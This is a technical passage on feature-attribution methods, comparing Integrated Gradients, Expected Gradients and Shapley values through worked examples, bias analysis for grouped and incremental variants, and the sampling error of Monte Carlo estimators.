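Logistic regression is a more ordinary case. Suppose the log-odds of an outcome are $-2 + 3x_1 + x_2$, and compare the input $(1,1)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$. The log-odds are linear, so IG and baseline Shapley both give attributions of 3 and 1 for them. The probability rises from about $0.119$ to $0.881$. Each of its partial derivatives is a coefficient times a common factor, so IG divides the rise of $0.762$ in the ratio 3 to 1, giving $0.571$ and $0.190$. Baseline Shapley gives $0.612$ and $0.150$.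 For feature 2, the IG attribution is about 27 per cent higher than the Shapley value, even though the model is smooth. When a classifier outputs a probability, the final S-shaped function creates interactions between features even if everything before it is additive.

EG is close to random-baseline Shapley when the mixed third and higher derivatives are small over the boxes between the input and the baselines, given the lengths of those boxes. Strong curvature in a single feature does not make the two differ, because its contribution cancels exactly, and neither do plain products of different features.

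The user can partly control the size of the boxes through the choice of $D$. Deng and colleagues mention a normal distribution centred on the input as one possible choice. If its standard deviation $\sigma$ is small and the model's derivatives up to fourth order are bounded, the gap for a single baseline is typically of order $\sigma^3$. Averaging over baselines removes the third-order term, because every baseline has a mirror image on the other side of $x$ for which that term has the opposite sign. The approximation gap is then of order $\sigma^4$, while the attributions are of order $\sigma^2$. But with such baselines, the attributions explain only how $x$ differs from its immediate neighbours. When $D$ is the training data, as is usual, most baselines are far from $x$. The third-order formula then no longer estimates the gap well, although the quadratic and multilinear parts of the model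 still contribute nothing to it.

### Comparisons on fitted models

The size of the gap in practice depends on the models that people fit. Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo ran two simulations with tabular data. They drew features independently and uniformly between $-1$ and 2, generated 10,000 noisy outputs from a known function, and fitted a neural network with ReLU activations, $\max(0, t)$. They computed IG and baseline Shapley for 100 random inputs, using the midpoint of the range, 0.5, as the baseline for every feature.

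The first function was additive:

$$\max(0,x_1) + x_2^3 + e^{-2x_3} + \frac{1}{1+|x_4|} + \sqrt{|x_5|}.$$

The two methods agree exactly for this function, but they differed for the fitted network, because a network trained on noisy data learns an additive function only approximately and also learns small interactions. The differences were about the same size for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, smaller for $x_5$ and much smaller for $x_4$. Feng and colleagues judged them not substantial.

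The second function had eight features and several kinds of interaction:

$$x_1 + \dots + x_8 + x_1x_2 + 0.5\,x_3x_4^2 + 2\max(x_5,x_6) + 1.5\,|x_7+x_8|.$$

Here the methods agree on the true function only for $x_1$ and $x_2$. The differences for the fitted network were not much larger than those for the true function, so in this case most of the disagreement came from the true function rather than from the network's errors in fitting it.

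For the term $0.5\,x_3x_4^2$, the closed forms show that the true difference has size $0.5\,|x_3-0.5|\,(x_4-0.5)^2/6$. This is at most $0.28$ in this range and averages about $0.05$ over uniformly drawn inputs, while the linear term $x_3$ alone contributes an attribution of average size $0.75$. The paper describes the differences overall as "not excessively big", which is fair for this term at least.

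Using the midpoint as the baseline helped keep the gap small, because no other single baseline is as close to the whole range. If EG instead draws its baselines from the same uniform distribution as the data, averaging the difference over $b$ replaces $(x_4-0.5)^2$ by $(x_4-0.5)^2 + 0.75$, where $0.75$ is the variance of a feature. The average size of the gap then roughly doubles, from about $0.05$ to about $0.09$. Replacing one central baseline with many spread-out ones can therefore move the attribution further from the matching Shapley value, even though some of the differences cancel.

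The simulations cover only two functions, and Feng and colleagues show the differences as histograms without summary statistics. They conclude that users can choose between the methods by convenience, and they recommend baseline Shapley for tabular work because it also applies to tree-based models, which have no useful gradients. The Taylor analysis doesn't apply directly to their networks. A ReLU network is linear on each of many small regions, so its third derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and the gap comes entirely from the kinks between regions. Deng and colleagues suggest studying a stand-in network that replaces ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation.

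*Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* compares IG with the Shapley value on a function that is nearly multilinear by construction. It starts from cohort Shapley, a method that needs only a table of data and predictions. Cohort Shapley defines the value of a set of features as the average prediction among the observations that are similar to the input on all of those features. Computing the Shapley values exactly takes time exponential in the number of features. To avoid this, Hama, Mase and Owen gradually shrink the weight of each dissimilar observation as $z$ moves from the baseline corner of the cube to the input corner, and apply IG to the resulting weighted average. This average is a ratio of two multilinear functions. The paper proves that if the number of features is much larger than the logarithm of the number of observations, the denominator is close to 1 over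 nearly all of the cube, so the ratio is nearly multilinear there.

That argument doesn't guarantee close agreement, because IG uses only the diagonal. Wherever the denominator is close to 1, the dissimilar observations have almost no weight left, so the average is already close to its final value. Most of the change that IG divides among the features happens near the baseline corner, in the small region that the proof leaves out. In experiments on 16 features of electron collisions recorded at CERN, though, the gradient version performed nearly as well as exact cohort Shapley in tests that insert or delete features in order of importance. These tests depend on how a method ranks the features, so two methods can score almost the same even if their numerical attributions differ.

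## Three uses of bins that link Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

IG moves all the features from $b$ to $x$ together, while baseline Shapley moves them one at a time, in every possible order. Other methods lie between these two. They divide the move into pieces, and the size of the pieces determines whether the result is closer to IG or to baseline Shapley. "Bin size" could refer to any of three quantities here:

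| Quantity | What it divides | Gives baseline Shapley | Gives IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size $g$ | The $d$ features, into groups that move together | $g = 1$ | $g = d$ |
| Increments per feature $r$ | Each feature's change, into $r$ parts that count as separate players | $r = 1$ | $r \to \infty$ |
| Path bin width $h$ | The line from $b$ to $x$, into intervals for numerical integration | never | $h \to 0$ |

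Changing $g$ or $r$ changes the exact value that a method computes, but changing $h$ affects only the numerical error, because the exact integral along the line does not depend on how finely one divides the line to evaluate it.

"Smaller bins" is also ambiguous between $g$ and $r$, since smaller groups lead towards baseline Shapley and finer increments lead towards IG. In both cases, the result depends on how closely together the features move. Features in the same group move at the same time. If each feature's change is instead split into many small parts, and the parts of all the features arrive in random order, every feature is about equally far along at any moment, so the features move almost together, as they do in IG.

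### Finer increments lead from baseline Shapley to IG

Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, study the change in a model's output between two given inputs, $b$ and $x$, such as a loan application that the model rejects and an altered version that it accepts. Baseline Shapley has one player per feature. Belahcen and Mussard divide each feature's change into $r$ equal parts and make every part a player, which gives $dr$ players. When $c_j$ parts of feature $j$ have joined, the feature has the value $b_j + (c_j/r)(x_j - b_j)$, regardless of which parts joined. Each feature's attribution is the sum of its parts' Shapley values.

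With $r = 1$ this is baseline Shapley. To see the effect of a larger $r$, take $f(x) = x_1x_2^2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, where baseline Shapley gives feature 1 an attribution of $1/2$ and IG gives it $1/3$. Let each of the $2r$ parts arrive at an independent random time, uniform between 0 and 1. This puts the parts in a random order. Suppose that a part of feature 1 arrives at time $t$, when $C$ parts of feature 2 have already arrived. The new part raises $x_1$ by $1/r$ while $x_2 = C/r$, so the output rises by $(1/r)(C/r)^2$. Each part of feature 2 has arrived by time $t$ with probability $t$, so $C$ has a binomial distribution and

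$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C/r)^2\big] = t^2 + \frac{t(1-t)}{r}.$$

The average of this over $t$ is $1/3 + 1/(6r)$. Each of the $r$ parts of feature 1 gains $1/r$ times this amount on average, so the attribution of feature 1 is

$$\frac13 + \frac{1}{6r}.$$

It equals 0.5 for $r = 1$, 0.35 for $r = 10$ and about 0.337 for $r = 50$. Doubling $r$ halves the distance to IG's value, so convergence is first-order.

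IG averages the $t^2$ term, because $x_2 = t$ at time $t$ on the diagonal. The other term comes from the random order. Feature 2 is sometimes ahead of feature 1 and sometimes behind it, and because $x_2^2$ is convex, being ahead adds more than being behind takes away. For $x_1x_2$ the two effects cancel, so every $r$ gives the same attributions.

The same argument works for other models through Owen's multilinear extension. Let $F$ be the model on the rescaled unit cube, and let each part of feature $j$ join independently with probability $u_j$. The expected output is

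$$B_r(u) = \sum_{c_1=0}^{r}\cdots\sum_{c_d=0}^{r} F\!\left(\tfrac{c_1}{r},\dots,\tfrac{c_d}{r}\right)\prod_{j=1}^d \binom{r}{c_j}u_j^{c_j}(1-u_j)^{r-c_j}.$$

This is the Bernstein polynomial of $F$, a standard tool for approximating functions. The Shapley values of any game are the IG attributions of its multilinear extension. By the chain rule, the Shapley values of the parts of feature $i$ therefore add up to the IG attribution of feature $i$ in $B_r$. If $F$ is continuously differentiable, the first derivatives of $B_r$ converge uniformly to those of $F$, so these sums converge to the IG attributions of $F$. If $F$ has three continuous derivatives, the sums differ from those attributions by at most order $1/r$.

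Belahcen and Mussard prove the limit for each interaction separately. They split the change in output into Harsanyi dividends and describe how each dividend builds up inside the cube using a function they call the residual interaction surface. Their theorem requires this surface to be continuously differentiable. As the number of parts of every feature in the interaction goes to infinity, a feature's share of the dividend converges to the integral of the surface's partial derivative along the diagonal. Adding these shares to the feature's own separate effect gives IG. The theorem doesn't cover tree ensembles, because their outputs jump from one value to another. It doesn't include a convergence rate, but elsewhere in the paper they give a rate of one over the number of players, which agrees with the calculation above.

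Their numerical test uses $x_1x_2^2 + x_3$. They report that feature 1's share of the interaction reaches 0.333 at $r = 50$, but the exact value there is 0.337, so the reported figure looks more like the limit. They treat the IG integral, which splits the interaction one third to two thirds, as the ground truth, and the equal split as a permanent bias. The test can therefore show only that their method converges to IG. It can't show that the equal split is wrong, because that split comes from baseline Shapley, which is also an exact Shapley value, for a game with different players.

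Because convergence is first-order, small changes between successive values of $r$ are weak evidence that the attribution is close to IG. The change per step shrinks like $1/r^2$, while the remaining distance shrinks like $1/r$. Belahcen and Mussard suggest increasing $r$ until no feature's share changes by more than, for example, 0.1 percentage points in three successive refinements. For $x_1x_2^2$, going from $r$ to $r+1$ changes the share by $1/(6r(r+1))$, so this rule stops at $r = 16$. The share is then still $1/96$ above its limit, which is about one percentage point, or ten times the tolerance.

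Evaluating every group of players would take $2^{qr}$ evaluations for an interaction among $q$ features. But the output depends only on how many parts of each feature are present, so Belahcen and Mussard can sum over $(r+1)^q$ grid points instead. That number is polynomial in $r$ but still exponential in $q$. For a change between two digit images that differ in 109 pixels, they used $r = 10$, which makes 1,090 players, and sampled 200 orders.

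On real data, finer increments change some explanations and leave most unchanged. Belahcen and Mussard found that the ranking of the changed features differed from the equal-split ranking for 17 of 138 credit applicants (12.3 per cent). When they compared two heart patients, the equal split gave cholesterol $+0.0034$ of an interaction worth $0.0103$, while the version with increments gave it $-0.0044$. They call the positive number a sign error, but it is more accurate to say that the two methods give opposite signs. The heart model was also a set of boosted trees, so the negative number is the value for one particular grid, and their theorem does not guarantee that it approaches a limit.

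### Refinement of players in general

Equal parts are convenient but not essential. *OperatorSHAP* uses a more general theorem from the theory of games with a continuum of players. The players there are the points of an interval or a region, and a coalition is any measurable subset $S$. Suppose that the value of a coalition depends only on $m$ of its measurements, so that

$$v(S) = F\big(\mu_1(S),\dots,\mu_m(S)\big),$$

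where $F$ is continuously differentiable with $F(0) = 0$ and each $\mu_j$ is a probability measure that gives no weight to single points. Cut the region into finitely many pieces, treat each piece as a player, and compute ordinary Shapley values. As the cuts get finer, these values converge to a limit that is the same for every refining sequence. Game theorists call this limit the asymptotic value. For the games described here it equals the Aumann–Shapley value, which the diagonal formula gives explicitly:

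$$\varphi(S) = \int_0^1 \sum_{j=1}^m \mu_j(S)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial u_j}(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

The increments of a model's features are a special case. We divide the interval $[0,1]$ into $d$ segments, one per feature, and let $\mu_j(S)$ be the fraction of segment $j$ that $S$ contains. If we subtract the output at the baseline from $F$, the diagonal formula gives segment $j$ exactly the IG attribution of feature $j$. One way to refine the players is to cut each segment into $r$ equal parts, but unequal parts lead to the same limit as long as they all shrink to zero.

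In *OperatorSHAP*, the players are locations in a physical field, such as points in a flow of air. The models, called neural operators, accept the same field on grids of different resolution. A finer grid has more players, and each receives a smaller Shapley value, so the paper multiplies the values by the number of players before comparing resolutions. In its example for the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the rescaled values come closer to the Aumann–Shapley density when the grid goes from 32 to 128 points.

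The theorem holds for one fixed game whose players are divided more and more finely. *OperatorSHAP* defines a new set of masks at every resolution, which also changes the game, a difference from the theorem that the paper acknowledges. Its comparisons between IG and sampled Shapley values are mixed. For a shallow-water model, the median correlation between the two rose from 0.729 with 64 grid cells to 0.915 with 256, then dipped to 0.898 with 1,024. For the Burgers equation, it fell from 0.999 with 64 cells to 0.958 with 1,024. Sampling error in the Shapley values may explain some of this fall, since the paper used the same number of model evaluations to estimate them at every grid size.

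### Smaller groups lead from IG to baseline Shapley

The other way to connect the two methods keeps one player per feature and lets several features move at once. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, define Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MBS) as follows:

1. Put the $d$ features in some order, and cut the order into consecutive groups of $g$ features. If $g$ doesn't divide $d$, the last group is smaller.
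2. Start with all features at their baseline values. Move the first group from $b$ to $x$ along a straight line, then the next group, and so on. Earlier groups stay at their values in $x$, and later ones wait at their values in $b$.
3. In each step, compute IG between the point where the step starts and the point where it ends. Only the features of the moving group get a non-zero attribution, because the others don't change.
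4. Average each feature's attribution over all $d!$ orders.

If $g = d$, all features are in one group and move together, and the result is IG. If $g = 1$, each step moves a single feature along one edge of the box between $b$ and $x$, and the result is baseline Shapley. For any $g$, the steps form a continuous path from $b$ to $x$, and completeness holds because the changes in output along the path add up to $f(x) - f(b)$. Schut and colleagues prove that MBS satisfies eight axioms, including completeness, for every group size. IG and baseline Shapley satisfy the same eight, so these axioms are no basis for choosing $g$.

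Averaging over all orders is impossible for an image, since even a small digit image of $28 \times 28$ pixels has about $3.2 \times 10^{1930}$ of them, so Schut and colleagues sample. Each draw takes one random order and, for each of its $K$ groups, a random position $\alpha_k$, uniform on $[0,1]$. For each group $k$, the estimator evaluates the gradient at the point where earlier groups are at $x$, group $k$ is a fraction $\alpha_k$ of the way from $b$ to $x$, and later groups are at $b$. It multiplies the partial derivatives of the features in group $k$ by their changes $x_i - b_i$ and ignores the other partial derivatives. This gives each feature one value per order, and the estimate is the average of these values over $N$ orders.

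The estimator is unbiased for MBS with the same $g$ for any number of draws, and it needs no numerical integration along the path. For a fixed order, averaging over $\alpha_k$ gives the IG integral for step $k$, and averaging over orders then gives MBS by definition. As with EG, completeness holds for the estimator's expected value but generally not for a finite sample. For each order, the estimator takes $K$ gradient evaluations, whereas sampling baseline Shapley directly takes $d + 1$ model evaluations. In their comparison with other attribution methods, Schut and colleagues used 8 groups for images with as many as 442,368 features.

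### The bias from grouping

An unbiased estimate of MBS is a biased estimate of baseline Shapley whenever the two differ. To find this bias for $f(x) = x_1x_2^2$, suppose the model has $d$ features and only the first two affect the output. The baseline is $(0,\dots,0)$ and the input is $(1,\dots,1)$. The other $d - 2$ features still take up places in the groups.

Suppose first that $g$ divides $d$. Given the place of feature 1, feature 2 is equally likely to be in any of the $d - 1$ other places, and $g - 1$ of these are in the same group. The probability that both features are in one group is therefore

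$$p = \frac{g-1}{d-1}.$$

If they share a group, they move together and feature 1 gets IG's value of $1/3$. If they don't, feature 1 gets 1 when its group comes later and 0 when it comes earlier. Each happens half the time, which gives $1/2$ on average. So feature 1 gets

$$\frac{p}{3} + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac12 - \frac{g-1}{6(d-1)}.$$

With $K = d/g$ groups, $p = (d-K)/(K(d-1))$, which is close to $1/K$ when $d$ is large and $K$ is much smaller than $d$. The bias therefore falls roughly in proportion to $1/K$. For $d = 784$, the number of pixels in a $28 \times 28$ image, feature 1 gets 0.333 with one group, 0.417 with two and 0.479 with eight. With 784 groups of one feature each, it gets exactly 0.5.

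This calculation applies to more than one function. Whenever a model is a sum of terms that each involve at most two features, the same two cases give

$$\mathrm{MBS}_i - \mathrm{BS}_i = \frac{g-1}{d-1}\,\big(\mathrm{IG}_i - \mathrm{BS}_i\big).$$

It also holds for every polynomial of degree three. The only cubic terms with three features are products such as $x_1x_2x_3$, which are multilinear. For a multilinear function, IG within a step equals the average over the orders in which the group's features could have moved separately, so grouping has no effect. For the same reason, MBS equals both IG and baseline Shapley at every $g$ for any sum of a multilinear function and one-feature functions.

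When more features interact, the bias can fall much more slowly. Consider

$$f(x) = x_1^2\,x_2x_3\cdots x_d,$$

again with all features moving from 0 to 1. The output stays at zero until the last group moves. Feature 1 is in that group with probability $1/K$, and if so, it gets a share of $2/(g+1)$, because its exponent is 2 and the exponents in the group sum to $g+1$. Since $Kg = d$, its attribution is

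$$\frac1K\cdot\frac{2}{g+1} = \frac{2}{d+K}.$$

For $d = 100$, this is 0.0198 with one group and 0.0100 with 100 groups. With ten groups it is 0.0182, so the bias is still 83 per cent of what it was with one group, rather than the 10 per cent expected if the bias were divided by $K$. For this function, the attribution gets near the Shapley value only when $K$ is comparable to the number of interacting features.

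### Many baselines

Belahcen and Mussard and Schut and colleagues state their results for a single baseline. To apply them to EG, average over $D$. For groups, this means drawing a new baseline $b$ from $D$ with each random order. The average of the resulting estimates is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{b\sim D}\big[\mathrm{MBS}_i(x,b)\big].$$

With $g = d$, each draw uses one baseline, one position and one gradient, as in the ordinary EG estimator. With $g = 1$, the exact average is random-baseline Shapley. If MBS has bias $p\,(\mathrm{IG}_i - \mathrm{BS}_i)$ for each baseline, its average over baselines has bias $p\,(\mathrm{EG}_i - \mathrm{RBS}_i)$, because $p$ doesn't depend on $b$.

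For increments, one averages the value with $r$ parts per feature over the same baselines. Each value converges to IG as $r$ grows, so the average converges to EG if $D$ is a finite data set. The same is true for a continuous $D$ on a bounded region if the model is continuously differentiable, with bounded derivatives, on the boxes between $x$ and the baselines. These conditions keep the attributions bounded, so the limit of the average equals the average of the limits.

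The function $x_1x_2^2$ again gives exact formulas. Let the input be 1 for both features and let $D$ be uniform on the unit square, so that the EG value for feature 1 is $11/36$ and the random-baseline Shapley value is $12/36$. With groups, feature 1 gets

$$\frac{12}{36} - \frac{1}{36}\cdot\frac{g-1}{d-1},$$

and with increments it gets

$$\frac{11}{36} + \frac{1}{36r}.$$

Averaging over many baselines narrows the range between the two methods here, but it doesn't change how the attribution depends on $g$ or $r$.

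### How many groups to use with a fixed budget

Someone estimating a Shapley value with $G$ gradient evaluations has to choose the number of groups $K$ and the number of orders $N$, with $G = NK$. More groups reduce the bias, but they leave each feature with fewer values to average, $N = G/K$, because each gradient gives values only for the features in the moving group.

Suppose that the bias is $c/K$ and that the value from a single order has the same variance $V$ for every $K$. The mean squared error relative to the Shapley value is the squared bias plus the variance of the average:

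$$\mathrm{MSE}(K) = \frac{c^2}{K^2} + \frac{VK}{G}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $2c^2/K^3 = V/G$, so the best number of groups is

$$K^* = \left(\frac{2c^2G}{V}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \mathrm{MSE}(K^*) = 3\left(\frac{cV}{2G}\right)^{2/3}.$$

The number of groups grows as $G^{1/3}$, the number of orders grows as $G^{2/3}$, and the squared error falls as $G^{-2/3}$. Halving the typical error therefore takes eight times as many gradients, whereas an ordinary Monte Carlo average needs four times as many to halve its distance from its own limit.

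In the example $x_1x_2^2$ with a single baseline at zero, $d = 784$ and $G = 7{,}840$, the bias constant is about $1/6$ and the variance for feature 1 is close to $1/4$, so $K^*$ is about 12. The table gives exact results for feature 1, whose Shapley value is 0.5, for numbers of groups that divide 784.

| Groups $K$ | Orders $N$ | Size of bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
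| 1 (IG) | 7,840 | 0.167 | 0.003 | 0.167 |
| 8 | 980 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| 14 | 560 | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| 28 | 280 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 784 (baseline Shapley) | 10 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.158 |

With one group, the estimate is precise but converges to the wrong value for this purpose. Using 784 groups corrects the limit, but ten orders are then far too few for a precise estimate. Any $K$ from 8 to 28 groups gives less than a fifth of the error at either extreme, so $K$ doesn't need to be exactly optimal.

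The calculation depends on assumptions that can fail. The bias is close to $c/K$ for terms with two features, but not for the long product above, where ten groups removed only a sixth of the bias. The variance also changes with $K$. For $x_1x_2^2$ it rises from 0.089 with one group to 0.25 with 784, mostly within the first few groups. If the products $(x_i - b_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ are bounded over the box, the variance is bounded for every $K$, but a model with very steep slopes can have a variance so large that the bound is of little use. The constants $c$ and $V$ also differ between features, but all features must share one $K$. For a feature with no gap between IG and baseline Shapley, $c$ is zero and extra groups only reduce the number of gradients averaged.

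The bias is also exactly zero at $g = 1$, where the formula $c/K$ would give $c/d$. The rate $G^{-2/3}$ therefore applies only to budgets for which $K^*$ is well below $d$. With a large enough budget, about two billion gradients in the example with 784 features, it is best to move the features one at a time. The squared error is then $Vd/G$, which falls at the usual Monte Carlo rate.

### GRALIS: a mixture with a different limit

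MBS mixes orders of features with straight paths and keeps completeness at every group size, but other mixtures lose it. One example is the method in *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026), a single-author preprint, which also starts from a random order. To find the attribution of feature $i$, the method returns to the baseline and moves feature $i$ and all earlier features together to their values in $x$, while later features stay at the baseline. It then averages the IG attribution of feature $i$ on this path over orders. The full definition also weights each set of earlier features by its closeness to the baseline and normalises the result, but the method differs from MBS even when all the weights are 1.

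In MBS, each step continues from the end of the last one, with earlier features already at their values in $x$. GRALIS restarts each step from $b$, so the changes in output no longer add up to $f(x) - f(b)$. For $x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the feature that comes first moves alone and gets an attribution of 0. The second feature moves together with the first and gets $\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha = 1/2$. The attributions therefore sum to $1/2$ in either order, although the output rises by 1. Fanale proves that for a multilinear model with constant weights, an interaction among $q$ features contributes only $1/q$ of its size to the sum of the attributions.

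The preprint checks this on

$$f(x) = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3 + 4x_1x_2 - x_1x_3 + 2x_2x_3,$$

with all features moving from 0 to 1. The output rises by 11. This function is multilinear, so baseline Shapley and IG agree, and both give $(3.5,\ 6,\ 1.5)$, which sums to 11. GRALIS gives $(2.75,\ 4.5,\ 1.25)$, which sums to 8.5. The three interactions are worth $4 - 1 + 2 = 5$ together, and GRALIS leaves out half of that.

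Fanale also proves how fast the sampled version converges. Let $m$ be the number of sampled orders, and let $k$ be the number of equal intervals, each of width $h = 1/k$, into which the method cuts every path. With constant weights and a model with bounded third derivatives, the estimate for feature $i$ differs from its exact GRALIS value by at most

$$\frac{B}{\sqrt{m\delta}} + \frac{|x_i - b_i|\,\|x-b\|_1^2\,M_3}{24k^2}$$

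with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $B$ is an upper limit on the size of $(x_i - b_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the points the method uses, $\|x-b\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes of all features, and $M_3$ is the largest third partial derivative in the box between $b$ and $x$. The error is therefore $O(1/\sqrt m) + O(1/k^2)$. More orders reduce only the sampling term and narrower path bins only the integration term, at a cost of $mdk$ gradient evaluations. A similar bound holds for the full method with its varying weights and normalisation.

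In the example with three features, increasing $m$ and $k$ moves the sum of the estimates towards 8.5. The missing 2.5 is still missing in the limit, and the error bound doesn't include it. Proving that an estimator converges therefore doesn't prove completeness, which has to be checked for the limit. On a set of breast-tissue images, Fanale reports that the attributions miss the change in output by about 0.40, and attributes this to the varying weights, the reduced interactions and the finite sampling. More computation would remove only the error from finite sampling.

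## Sampling baselines and path points: conditions and rates

As an algorithm, the EG estimator has two steps:

1. For each of $N$ draws, take a fresh baseline $b$ and an independent fresh position $\alpha$, and record for every feature the term $T_i = (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)$.
2. Report the average of the terms for each feature and its standard error $s_i/\sqrt N$, where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the recorded terms.

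Each term has mean $\mathrm{EG}_i(x)$, so the estimator is unbiased for every $N$. Sampling the positions at random avoids the integration error that comes from evaluating the gradient at fixed points on each line. Using more baselines can't remove that error.

As practical checks, Mei and Lin recommend standard errors, a fixed random seed, and the completeness residual, which is the difference between the sum of the estimated attributions and $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(b)]$. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't make it more accurate. The residual can reveal a poor estimate, but a small residual doesn't guarantee a good one. For $f(x) = A\,x_1x_2(x_2-x_1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, a draw at position $\alpha$ gives the two features attributions of $-A\alpha^2$ and $A\alpha^2$. These sum to zero, and the change in output is also zero, so the residual is zero after a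 single draw. Yet that draw's estimate for feature 2 could be anything between 0 and $A$, when the exact value is $A/3$.

### What each guarantee requires

| Condition on the terms | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| The mean of $\lvert T_i\rvert$ is finite | The estimate converges to $\mathrm{EG}_i(x)$ with probability 1 |
| The variance $\sigma_i^2$ of $T_i$ is finite | The standard error is $\sigma_i/\sqrt N$, and a confidence interval is available for large $N$ |
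| $\lvert T_i\rvert \le B$ for all $d$ features | The largest error among the features has a bound that grows as $\sqrt{\log d/N}$ |

The one-feature function $f(x) = \sqrt x$ with input 1 shows how these conditions differ. Its slope is infinite at zero. With the single baseline 0, each term is $1/(2\sqrt\alpha)$, which has mean 1, so the estimate converges to the correct attribution. But the mean square is the integral of $1/(4\alpha)$ from 0 to 1, which is infinite. The sample standard deviation therefore keeps growing as draws accumulate, and the usual confidence interval is not guaranteed to have its stated coverage. For the fourth root of $x$, the typical error falls only as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many draws.

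If the baselines are instead uniform on $[0,1]$, few sampled points lie close to zero and the variance for $\sqrt x$ is $11/144$, but the terms are still unbounded. With baselines uniform on $[1/4, 1]$, no term exceeds 0.75 and all three guarantees apply. Whether the conditions hold therefore depends on $f$, $x$ and $D$ together.

If the set of baselines is finite and the gradient is continuous, all three conditions hold, because the lines from the baselines to $x$ stay in a bounded region. The constant $B$ can still be far larger than a typical term.

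If the variance is finite, the central limit theorem gives an approximate 95 per cent interval, the estimate plus or minus $1.96\,s_i/\sqrt N$. To choose $N$ in advance, one can compute $s_i$ from a pilot run. An interval of half-width $\varepsilon$ then requires about $(1.96\,s_i/\varepsilon)^2$ draws.

An interval for each feature separately says little about the worst of thousands of pixels. If every term lies between $-B$ and $B$, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the error for one feature exceeds $\varepsilon$ to $2\exp(-N\varepsilon^2/(2B^2))$. Adding this probability over the $d$ features shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

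$$\max_i \big|\widehat{\mathrm{EG}}_i - \mathrm{EG}_i(x)\big| \le B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2d/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The features' errors are dependent because they share the same gradients, but adding up probabilities doesn't require independence. For $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is $2.7B/\sqrt N$ for one feature, $4.6B/\sqrt N$ for 784 and $5.8B/\sqrt N$ for 442,368 features.

Fanale also covers all features at once by allowing each an error probability of $\delta/d$, but it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which depends only on the variance, so the sampling part of the bound grows as $\sqrt d$. For 784 features, it would be about $125B/\sqrt N$ for plain averages like those in EG, or about 27 times the Hoeffding bound. The larger bound comes from the choice of inequality and doesn't mean that the estimates converge more slowly.

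### Many baselines, one position each

Some implementations draw a baseline and then evaluate several positions on its line. Splitting the variance of one draw shows what this costs. By the law of total variance,

$$\operatorname{Var}(T_i) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_b\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x,b)\big]}_{\sigma_b^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_b\big[\operatorname{Var}_\alpha(T_i \mid b)\big]}_{\sigma_\alpha^2}.$$

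The part $\sigma_b^2$ comes from differences between baselines and would remain even if one computed IG exactly for each baseline. The part $\sigma_\alpha^2$ comes from the choice of position on a given line.

Suppose there are $M$ independent baselines with $J$ independent positions on each line, for a total of $G = MJ$ gradients. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{MJ} = \frac{J\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\alpha^2}{G}.$$

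For a fixed $G$, this is smallest at $J = 1$, because extra positions on one line reduce only the second part, while a new baseline reduces both. This comparison assumes independent positions. Spreading them evenly reduces the second part further.

The function $x_1x_2^2$ with input $(1,1)$ and uniform baselines on the unit square again gives exact numbers. The term for feature 1 is $(1-b_1)(b_2 + \alpha(1-b_2))^2$. Its mean is $11/36$ and its mean square is $137/900$, so its variance is 0.0589. Averaging over $\alpha$ first and taking the variance over $b$ gives $\sigma_b^2 = 0.0437$, which leaves $\sigma_\alpha^2 = 0.0152$. With 100 gradients, the possible divisions compare as follows:

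| Baselines $M$ | Positions per baseline $J$ | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.00059 | 0.024 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.0010 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.0023 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0045 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0438 | 0.209 |

Ten baselines with ten positions each give almost eight times the variance of 100 baselines with one position each. Using one position per baseline is still better when positions contribute most of the variance. In the saturating example with input 2 and baselines 0 and 1, a single sample has variance 0.75, of which 0.5 comes from the position. With 100 gradients, the variance is 0.0075 for $100 \times 1$ and 0.03 for $10 \times 10$.

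Sampling several positions per baseline can be more efficient if fetching a baseline is slow. If fetching one takes as long as $c$ gradient evaluations, two positions are more efficient than one when $c > 2\sigma_b^2/\sigma_\alpha^2$, a threshold of about 5.8 for $x_1x_2^2$. Baselines are usually in memory already, so $c$ is close to zero.

Anyone who uses several positions per baseline should compute the standard error from the $M$ baseline averages. Treating all $MJ$ terms as independent would give about 0.023 for the $10 \times 10$ design, roughly a third of the true 0.067.

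### When sampling error falls below the approximation gap

The approximation gap for feature 1 in this example is $1/36$, or 0.028. The standard error of the EG estimate falls to this size after about 76 draws. From then on, most of the squared distance to the Shapley value comes from the gap, and further draws bring the estimate closer to EG rather than SHAP. The terms for feature 2 have a variance of 0.156, so its estimate reaches the same point after about 200 draws.

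| Draws $N$ | Standard error around EG | Root mean squared distance from the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (Captum's default) | 0.108 | 0.112 |
| 76 | 0.028 | 0.039 |
| 200 (the SHAP library's default) | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.028 |

With 10,000 draws, a 95 per cent confidence interval covers the EG value about 95 per cent of the time but almost never covers the Shapley value, because the estimator converges to the EG value.

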